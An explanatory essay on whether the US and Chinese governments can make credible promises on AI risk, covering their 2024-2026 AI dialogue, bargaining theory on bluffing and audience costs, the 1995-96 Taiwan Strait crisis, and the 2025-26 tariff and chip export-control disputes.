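# Credible commitments and bluffing in US-China agreements on AI risk

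## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China are home to most of the world's leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have talked on and off about its risks since 2024. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a standing dialogue about AI and a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Some researchers want the two governments to go much further, for instance by capping the computing power that goes into new systems. This raises the question of whether either government could make a promise about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that the other would have reason to believe.

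Suppose two bakers on the same street agree to close on Sundays. Each has made a promise, a statement about future conduct on which the other will rely. A baker's promise is credible if keeping it will be in that baker's own interest when Sunday comes. A baker who opened alone would gain a day of extra sales, but the rival would open the following Sunday, and both would end up working seven days a week for the same customers. If both bakers value their free Sundays more than one day of extra sales, both promises are credible. They are also verifiable, because either baker can walk past the other's shop and see whether it is open. A promise not to prepare Monday's dough in the back room on Sunday night might be just as sincere, but the other baker could not check it.

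### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them the previous November in California. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. Both sides called the talks constructive. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The delegations published no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. However, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

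AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Fudan University (2026) was hopeful, writing that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on US-China technology relations from Stanford's DigiChina, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. In late July the Chinese foreign ministry was still saying it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to a headline on the state portal China.com.cn, *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识* (2026).

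The talks then began inside the trade negotiations. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, as Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) reported. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI at this round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry meant the first under the trade consultation mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that He Lifeng and Bessent led the AI discussion themselves. Diplomats and security officials had held the Geneva talks, while the New York talks were between officials who negotiate tariffs, who have more to trade with but also more quarrels that could spill over into AI.

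Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that Friday night. The next day the Chinese government published its own list of outcomes, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full. AI is seventh of the eight items. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both governments' wording on AI, which differs slightly.

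| | White House fact sheet | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

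The Trump administration prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" (SI), which can confuse readers because AI researchers use the term for machines far more able than any human. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new name. The next day's Chinese text used "AI" throughout. Chinese officials may have accepted the term only for conversation with Americans, or the White House may have overstated what they accepted. The name matters little, since both governments know what it refers to, but even on a minor point, one government's report of an agreement is weak evidence of what the other has agreed to.

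The dates matter a little more. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording and broken the Chinese one.

The versions agree only that the two governments will "exchange views" on risks and benefits and set up a channel. Neither version obliges anyone to disclose a model's abilities, delay a release or stop a project. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts told the network that the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That assessment seems to fit the AI item too.

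### The November session

Public reports up to early December do not show whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Phoenix TV's report on the same speech, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), listed the warning channel among the things the American side still hoped to build with China. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come.

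Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to map out an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's French-language report, *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), adds that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep the technology under human control. The next day, Bessent described the results of the trip on American television. He counted an understanding on military decisions among the main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article, a Reuters report of the interview, does not mention a session of the dialogue.

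On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. According to the article's photo caption, the next dialogue was still due in November, but the caption may have been out of date, so it is weak evidence that officials had not met.

Both governments' texts call for an "exchange" without specifying who must attend or what must come of it. On a loose reading, both kept their word whatever else happened that month, since two presidents who spend a few minutes on AI in Shenzhen have arguably had an exchange. The governments know whether their officials sat down for a proper session. Outsiders trying to judge how well either side keeps its promises on AI do not, even though a promise to meet is about the easiest kind to keep and to show.

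### Chips, compute and the American lead

Much of the bargaining is about hardware. A developer trains an AI model by feeding it vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The arithmetic for these adjustments is done on AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of calculations at the same time. A developer of frontier models links many thousands of these chips in data centres and runs them for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users requires additional chips. This computing power is called compute, and engineers often count it in arithmetic operations. More compute has generally produced more capable models, although better methods also let developers do more with the same amount.

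American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips. The US government uses export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, to decide which of these chips Chinese customers may buy. In November 2026 the most advanced chip on offer to China was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres in other countries where Chinese firms can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". Bessent is not a neutral judge of the US lead, and its consequences depend heavily on how long it is.

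While the United States leads in compute, it has something it can offer or withhold in negotiations. The lead also means that the same promise would affect the two countries differently. If both froze their compute at today's level, the United States would keep its advantage and China would give up the chance to close the gap. If both accepted a common ceiling high enough for China to grow into, the limit would constrain mainly the United States. Each government can therefore suspect that the other's proposal is about winning and only incidentally about safety.

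Both governments have given grounds for the suspicion. The Chinese delegation used the Geneva talks on risk to complain about restrictions on its industry. Trump said at the September summit that he did not want new guardrails because they might endanger American leadership in AI, and Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The leaders were friendly in Shenzhen, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still listed AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved issues. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente, which depends on a trade-war truce that the two governments have so far kept extending.

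### Three promises to test

Three possible promises make useful test cases, because keeping them would cost the two governments very different amounts.

Incident reporting is a promise to warn the other side when one's own AI system causes or threatens serious harm. The two governments have agreed to this in principle, since both have said they will set up a channel. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it, or what kind of notice each side would give. EconoTimes found that by mid-November, public statements still did not name the people who would staff the channel or describe what would happen after an alert. If the governments have agreed on when to use the channel, they have not said so publicly.

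Military restraint covers promises to keep AI out of certain military decisions, or to keep humans in them. The Lima statement makes such a promise for nuclear weapons, and the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen applies to any major military operation. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards, but they are hard to assess because the report of the interview doesn't describe them and neither side has done so in public. In September, the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which would apply to all crises.

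The United States and China have not agreed on a compute limit, which would cap the computing power that a developer may use for one training run or that one party may hold. American export controls restrict China's supply of compute, but the United States imposes them unilaterally. China has promised nothing in connection with them, and they do not limit how much compute American developers can build.

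None of these statements is a treaty, and neither government has presented them as obligations under international law. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the September summit ended without a binding deal on AI, and quoted Greer as confirming "no specific new AI developments". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump used the APEC meeting in Shenzhen to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, on the same day that Xi asked for closer coordination on safety. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement limiting AI development. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

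## Bluffing: when a threat is believed

Governments usually apply pressure when they ask each other for promises. The United States can threaten to cut off chips unless China accepts a limit on its AI projects. China can threaten to cut off rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. Either threat is useful only if the other government thinks it might be real.

A bluff is a threat that its maker would not carry out if the other side refused to give way. Suppose one of the two bakers threatens to sell bread at half price for a month if the other opens next Sunday. The threat is a bluff if the baker would leave prices alone to avoid losing income. Bluffing is misrepresenting what you will do, which differs from lying about a fact, such as falsely claiming to have enough savings to last through a price war, though a bluffer may tell such a lie to make the threat more convincing.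 If the baker intends to cut prices but later decides not to because flour has doubled in cost, the threat was sincere. If the rival stays shut, nobody else finds out whether the baker was bluffing.

Sometimes even the person making a threat doesn't know whether it is a bluff. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer who the seller knows would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but who declares that $16,000 is the limit. If the seller gives in, the buyer may have fooled him, may have told him the truth, or may have been so sure of success that he never considered what he would do next. Historians who search the archives for a bluff can run into this problem, because leaders may never have decided what they would do if the other side refused.

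### Why a warning alone proves little

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments ever fight when both sides know that fighting is costly. In his example, two players divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

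In general, suppose A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of c on A and d on B, measured as shares of what is at stake. A should accept any share larger than p − c, and B should accept any deal that leaves A with less than p + d. The bargaining range between these limits has width c + d, so the more the two sides would lose by fighting, the more deals both prefer to fighting. Fearon assumes that the stakes can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling. Under those assumptions, the argument applies to an embargo as well as to a war.

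The two sides can still fail to reach any deal in the range, because each has private information, meaning that it knows things about its own strength, plans and resolve that the other does not. Resolve is how much a side is willing to lose to get its way. If both players in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can give both that much. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. If a government softened its demands whenever its opponent announced that it would fight, every opponent would make the announcement, whether or not it meant to fight, and the government would learn nothing from it. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that a side can make without losing anything, even if it is false.

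Fearon's main illustration comes from July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. Germany's state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. The warning was accurate, but it did little to change German minds because the Germans knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing.

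Governments may also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces. In general, a government that reveals its plans also helps its opponent prepare. A government with access to an unreleased AI model would face a similar choice about whether to reveal what it can do, since a convincing demonstration might impress a rival but also show it what to copy.

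### Raising the price of a bluff

A government that means to carry out its threat needs a costly signal to be believed, meaning an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it fails to follow through. The money spent on mobilisation is gone whatever happens next, so spending it shows how much the government cares without changing what it will prefer to do later. Tying hands does change that preference, because it makes backing down worse, and the government may suffer nothing if the threat succeeds. Real acts often combine the two, as when a president sends ships abroad at great expense and announces it on television.

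A person can gain by giving up an option, as in Schelling's example of a house buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling compared this to a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, which leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid a crash.

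The tactic can fail if the other side doesn't know about the commitment, or if the seller pays the third party to cancel the bet. If both drivers speed up at the same moment, they crash. Still, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the United States needed a way after 1945 to make believable threats to go to war over its global interests, and that Schelling supplied one in theory.

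Politicians can make public statements that would be embarrassing to abandon. The political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat or promise is called an audience cost. Some evidence suggests that politicians read signals roughly as the theory assumes. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both hand-tying and sunk-cost signals affected their judgements of a foreign leader's resolve. The members were answering a questionnaire, though, and might judge signals differently under the pressure of a crisis.

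### A worked example

In a simple model, a sender may threaten a receiver. A quarter of senders are resolved and always make threats that they would carry out. The rest are unresolved and would back down if the receiver resisted. The receiver loses 4 if it gives way, 10 if it resists and the threat is carried out, and nothing if it resists a bluff. If a share q of threats are real, the receiver loses 10q on average by resisting, so it should give way only if 10q is at least 4, which means at least 40% of threats are real.

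If every unresolved sender bluffed, only 25% of threats would be real, so the receiver would always resist and bluffing would be pointless. But if none of them bluffed, every threat would be real and the receiver would always give way, so an unresolved sender would gain by bluffing. In the stable outcome, 40% of threats are real and the receiver is indifferent between resisting and giving way. If b is the share of unresolved senders who bluff, then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75b) = 0.4, so b = 0.5. Out of 160 senders, for example, 40 are resolved and 60 of the other 120 bluff, so 40 of the 100 threats are real.

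The receiver's behaviour must also leave unresolved senders indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing, or they would all bluff or all stop. Suppose a successful bluff gains 6 and a called bluff loses a, the audience cost. If the receiver resists with probability r, a bluff gains 6(1 − r) and loses ar on average. These are equal when r = 6/(6 + a). The receiver therefore resists three-quarters of threats if a is 2, and half if a is 6.

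| Out of 100 threats | Audience cost of 2 | Audience cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver resists | 75 | 50 |
| Sender carries out a real threat | 30 | 20 |
| Sender backs down from a bluff | 45 | 30 |
| Real threat succeeds | 10 | 20 |
| Bluff succeeds | 15 | 30 |

Governments don't choose at random whether to resist, so the probabilities are better read as how often governments would resist across many similar disputes, or as how unsure a sender is about the particular government it faces.

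Unresolved senders bluff exactly as often under the higher audience cost, because the receiver's own losses of 4 and 10 determine how many bluffs it will tolerate. But the receiver resists less, so there are fewer fights and twice as many successful bluffs. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimated audience costs for individual countries, also found mixed effects. Higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, because they help it stand firm later, but discourage its opponents from starting them. On balance, the paper found, larger costs would make the world more peaceful.

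Unlike audience costs, some losses fall on the sender as soon as it makes a threat, before the receiver answers. If that loss were 7, no unresolved sender would bluff, since success brings only 6, but a resolved sender who valued success at 12 would still make the threat. Very large audience costs can also end bluffing. Suppose carrying out the threat would leave an unresolved sender 9 worse off. It would back down if the audience cost were 6, but it would carry out the threat if the audience cost were 10, so the threat would no longer be a bluff. The house buyer's bet works in the same way.

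The 40% threshold depends on what the sender asks for. If the receiver lost 9 by giving way, instead of 4, it would hold out unless at least 90% of threats were real. A government that threatens sanctions to get a phone line for AI incidents therefore needs much less credibility than one that threatens the same sanctions to get a compute limit.

### Whether China's leaders pay for backing down

Fearon suggested in 1994 that democracies would generally be better at committing themselves to their threats, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. If so, American threats should be easier to believe than Chinese ones. But Chinese leaders also face public pressure, and Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that they can show resolve by letting nationalists protest. Street protests are risky for an authoritarian government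 and hard to suppress, so foreigners can treat the decision to allow them as some evidence of resolve.

The Chinese authorities permitted anti-American demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but repressed them in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Chinese citizens died in both incidents, so public anger alone does not explain the difference. According to a summary by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR 2014), Weiss argues that allowing protest shows resolve and makes compromise harder, while stopping it reassures the other side and leaves room for diplomacy. On this reading, Beijing wanted to show resolve in 1999 and flexibility in 2001.

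The two cases fit this pattern, but they could also fit other explanations. A government may forbid protests because it is afraid of them, or allow them because forbidding them would look unpatriotic. When there are no protests, foreign officials have to guess whether the government wants to compromise or is afraid of protests.

Survey experiments test more directly whether the Chinese public would punish a retreat. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented people in China with a hypothetical conflict with Japan in 2015 and varied how their leaders got out of it. Approval rose above the baseline when the leaders turned to economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, pointed to the economic cost of conflict, or accepted United Nations mediation. It did not rise when they gave in to American military threats, and giving in may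 even have made respondents more hostile. A Chinese leader with a decent excuse can apparently escape much of the audience cost, but an American threat meant to force a retreat may take the excuse away.

The wording of the original threat also matters. Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two further experiments on Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports that respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, which looks very much like an audience cost. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Weiss had similarly noted in Good Authority's *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* that respondents liked symbolic displays of resolve even when no tough action followed. Beijing can therefore commit itself with an explicit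 threat, or win approval with a vague one and remain free not to act. Disapproving in a survey is also very different from being able to remove a leader, so even explicit threats may bind Beijing less than the answers suggest.

Foreigners seem to take Chinese public anger into account. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 experts on international affairs in several countries about a hypothetical crisis. When the crisis was private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After Chinese public opinion was added to the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than experts elsewhere in the region to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But Chinese publicity was more likely to push experts towards a military response and standing firm than towards caution and compromise, which is presumably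 not the effect Beijing would want.

Emotion may partly explain this. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, 2026) found, in a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries, that dislike of China predicted high estimates of its resolve about as strongly as beliefs about its military and economic power did. People who are more likely to believe that China will do what it says may therefore be less willing to make a deal with it.

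### What the sceptics found in the archives

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders almost always avoided threats that would commit them unambiguously, because they wanted to learn about the opponent before deciding how far to go. Their publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech. No dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat, and the hawkish publics that punished weakness would have done so without any threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to reason about democratic politics the way audience-cost theory requires.

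A vague threat is easy to abandon. A leader who has promised "grave consequences" can later say that a boycott was grave enough, or that the opponent's action was not the kind the warning covered. Snyder and Borghard note that Fearon conceded in 1997 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and then retreat. In his signalling model, such bluffing does not occur in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does.

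The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 after studying a set of older crises. He argued that democratic leaders prefer not to bind themselves with public threats, that opponents pay little attention when they do, and that other factors better explain who won. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) replied that the first two claims conflict, because leaders have reason to avoid public threats only if the threats bind them, and opponents would be foolish to ignore threats that do. Slantchev also drew on Trachtenberg's own cases, such as the 1911 crisis over Morocco, in which the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling and the German government then suffered serious political damage from what looked like a humiliating defeat.

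Audience costs are also hard to observe in history. If leaders fear them, they will avoid the bluffs that would incur them, leaving few cases to study. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge this problem, which is partly why they examined how crises unfolded instead of counting how they ended.

Slantchev's argument is better support for the claim that audience costs exist than for the claim that they win disputes. Trachtenberg's cases also show that leaders can have other reasons to avoid clear threats, such as fear of provoking the opponent. Slantchev accepts that Trachtenberg is right that the outcomes of many crises had other causes. An explicit public threat from Washington or Beijing is thus some evidence of resolve. The vague warnings that both governments issue much more often are weaker evidence.

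### The Taiwan Strait, 1995–96

In the spring of 1995, American officials assured Beijing that they would not give a visa to Lee Teng-hui, the president of Taiwan, who wanted to speak at Cornell University. Congress then voted almost unanimously in favour of the visit, and in May President Bill Clinton let Lee come. The administration had probably given the assurance sincerely and dropped it under pressure, but it looked like deception to Beijing, which had no easy way to tell the difference.

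China fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan in July 1995 and held further exercises that year. In March 1996, in the weeks before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it fired more missiles into waters near the island's two main ports. The American defence secretary, William Perry, warned a visiting Chinese official of "grave consequences" if Chinese weapons hit Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, though not into the strait. President Lee Teng-hui won the election comfortably on 23 March, the exercises ended, and China did not attack.

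Whether China was bluffing, and whether the carriers called that bluff, depends on what China had threatened. Its standing threat was to use force if Taiwan moved to formal independence, which Taiwan did not do. Beijing had not publicly promised to attack if Lee won, so its restraint after the election did not break its word. If the missiles were meant to frighten voters away from Lee, they failed, but that does not necessarily make them a bluff.

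The American threat is just as hard to judge. China may have held back because of the carriers, or it may never have planned to attack. Perry's phrase was vague in the way Snyder and Borghard describe, and it left Clinton free to choose almost any response. Sending the carriers committed him more. If Chinese missiles had struck Taiwan while two American carrier groups stood by, doing nothing would have badly hurt his chances of re-election that November. He might have suffered much of that harm even without a threat, because voters could have blamed him simply for abandoning Taiwan.

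China's military preparations are some evidence of whether it was bluffing. It lacked the ships to land a large army on Taiwan, so a threat of full invasion was implausible. But it could have fired on the island or disrupted its shipping, so its other threats of force were not necessarily empty. The absence of protests in Chinese cities is even weaker evidence. According to NCUSCR, Beijing has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue Chinese nationalists care about most. It probably forbids them more because they would endanger the government than because it lacks resolve.

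To settle the matter, historians would need records, written before the crisis ended, of what each leadership had decided to do if the other went further. Such records may not exist, since Clinton and his Chinese counterpart, Jiang Zemin, may both have put off deciding. Over the following decades, China invested heavily in submarines and missiles that could keep American carriers at a distance. This suggests that its leaders thought the United States might really intervene, but it is not evidence of whether Clinton would have done so.

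## What the tariff and export-control threats of 2025 and 2026 showed

The trade war of 2025 is better evidence of who was bluffing than the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. Historians still argue about 1996 because China and the United States both stopped before they had to show what they would do next. In the trade war, which was partly over AI chips, the two governments made explicit threats and carried out several of them within days. However, the stakes were money and supplies, not lives.

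### The tariffs of April 2025

Trump put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and doubled it in March. He blamed China for the flow of fentanyl into the United States. China retaliated both times, and its March tariffs hit $21 billion of American farm exports, according to AsiaOne's *How Trump and Xi went from tariff war to trade truce* (2026). China also restricted exports of five metals that arms makers and clean-energy companies need.

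On 2 April, Trump announced a further 34% tariff on China as part of a package of tariffs on most of the world. China matched it two days later and began to require export licences for seven rare earths. On 7 April, Trump threatened to add another 50 percentage points unless China withdrew its new tariff within a day. China refused, and the United States added the 50 points on 9 April. China did the same. Trump then raised the rate to 125%. China followed on 11 April, saying that it would ignore any further increase because American goods could no longer sell in China. With the fentanyl tariffs included, the American rate was 145%.

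At these rates most trade between the two countries is unprofitable, and both governments soon made exceptions. The United States exempted smartphones and computers from its highest tariffs within days, and China quietly exempted some American goods that its factories needed. In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, the United States from 145% to 30% and China from 125% to 10%. In August they extended the cuts for another 90 days.

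The two sides soon disagreed about what they had promised in Geneva. American officials thought that China would export rare earths freely again, but China was slow to issue licences, and some foreign carmakers ran out of magnets and had to stop production. A day after the deal, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, and Chinese officials objected. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts to China, and threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas. In London on 9 and 10 June, negotiators agreed that China would speed up its licences and the United States would lift the newest restrictions.

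### The affiliates rule, rare earths and Busan

The next round began with a technical change to American export controls. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Until September 2025, a listed company could often avoid this requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule of 29 September extended the restrictions to any company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The department borrowed this test from American financial sanctions, which add the stakes of several owners together (International Trade Insights, 2025). If two listed companies each held 30% of a battery maker, for example, the battery maker now needed a licence too. The rule came two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, and Beijing treated it as a hostile act.

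On 9 October, China announced much wider rare-earth controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. Officials would decide case by case on licences for rare earths used in advanced chips or in AI research with possible military uses. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the controls also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Most of these rules were due to start on 8 November or 1 December.

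Trump responded the next day by threatening an extra 100% tariff from 1 November and export controls on critical software. He also threatened to restrict sales of Boeing parts. A week later, he told an interviewer that such a high tariff was not sustainable.

Trump and Xi settled the dispute with a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States halved its fentanyl tariff to 10% and suspended the affiliates rule for a year. China suspended the October controls for a year. It also promised to buy American soybeans again and to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Both sides suspended special port fees on each other's ships, and Trump dropped the 100% tariff before it took effect. China kept the rare-earth licences it had introduced in April 2025. In November 2026, shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As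 Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### Selling chips to China

American policy on AI chips changed direction several times over the same period. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, reducing its performance just enough to comply with earlier export controls. In April 2025, during the tariff escalation, the US government began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales and cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the negotiations over rare earths. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

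By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, which they said might contain security flaws. So either the American concession was worth less to China than it had seemed in April, or Beijing wanted to give that impression while it built up its own chip industry.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously refused nearly all applications to sell such chips to China, but would now judge each one separately. Its conditions include a cap on the volume of a chip sold to China, set at half the volume sold in the United States. The seller must also have each product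 tested by an independent laboratory in the United States and show that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American customers.

Trump did not present the H200 decision as a reward for anything China had done. It may have been one of the concessions made for the truce, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, and some American officials argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would be slower to create alternatives. The decision is therefore poor evidence that Chinese threats worked.

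### Retaliation during the truce

The truce survived 2026, but both governments still added restrictions. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, including those he had imposed over fentanyl. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10% duty on imports from all countries, and in July the United States imposed 12.5% tariffs on 60 trading partners, including China, for allegedly failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. American agencies also banned new models of Chinese drones and internet routers. They added more than 40 Chinese companies to a forced-labour blacklist one day after the two countries' top negotiators met.

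China retaliated on 5 August. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had barred Chinese organisations from dealing with seven American companies and organisations, tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reported that the ministry called its response "overall restrained" but warned that it would take further measures if the United States introduced new restrictions on Chinese companies.

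The Eurasia Group, a consultancy, pointed out that Beijing could easily reverse these measures in the talks that followed. Peter Alexander of Z-Ben Advisors, a Shanghai consultancy, thought both governments were inventing restrictions to have something to trade away before Xi's visit to Washington. The Eurasia Group also said the truce would be at risk if the United States restricted Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, or stopped Chinese firms from using advanced chips through cloud services.

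On 23 September, Bessent announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027 instead of expiring on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that he did not promise a larger deal by then. The two governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, which China's commerce ministry welcomed, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Each side would cut tariffs on that amount. By 9 November, when China formally extended its own suspensions, the governments had not settled the details.

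### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent them in a country such as Malaysia and train its models over the internet. On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. They also need one to ship such chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling.

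The department defined a significant amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Developers train frontier models on many times that number.

The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the text. Data centres that were already providing a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. This explains why Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule applied immediately, while CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new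 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that companies had 90 days to obtain licences. The department will accept public comments until 19 January.

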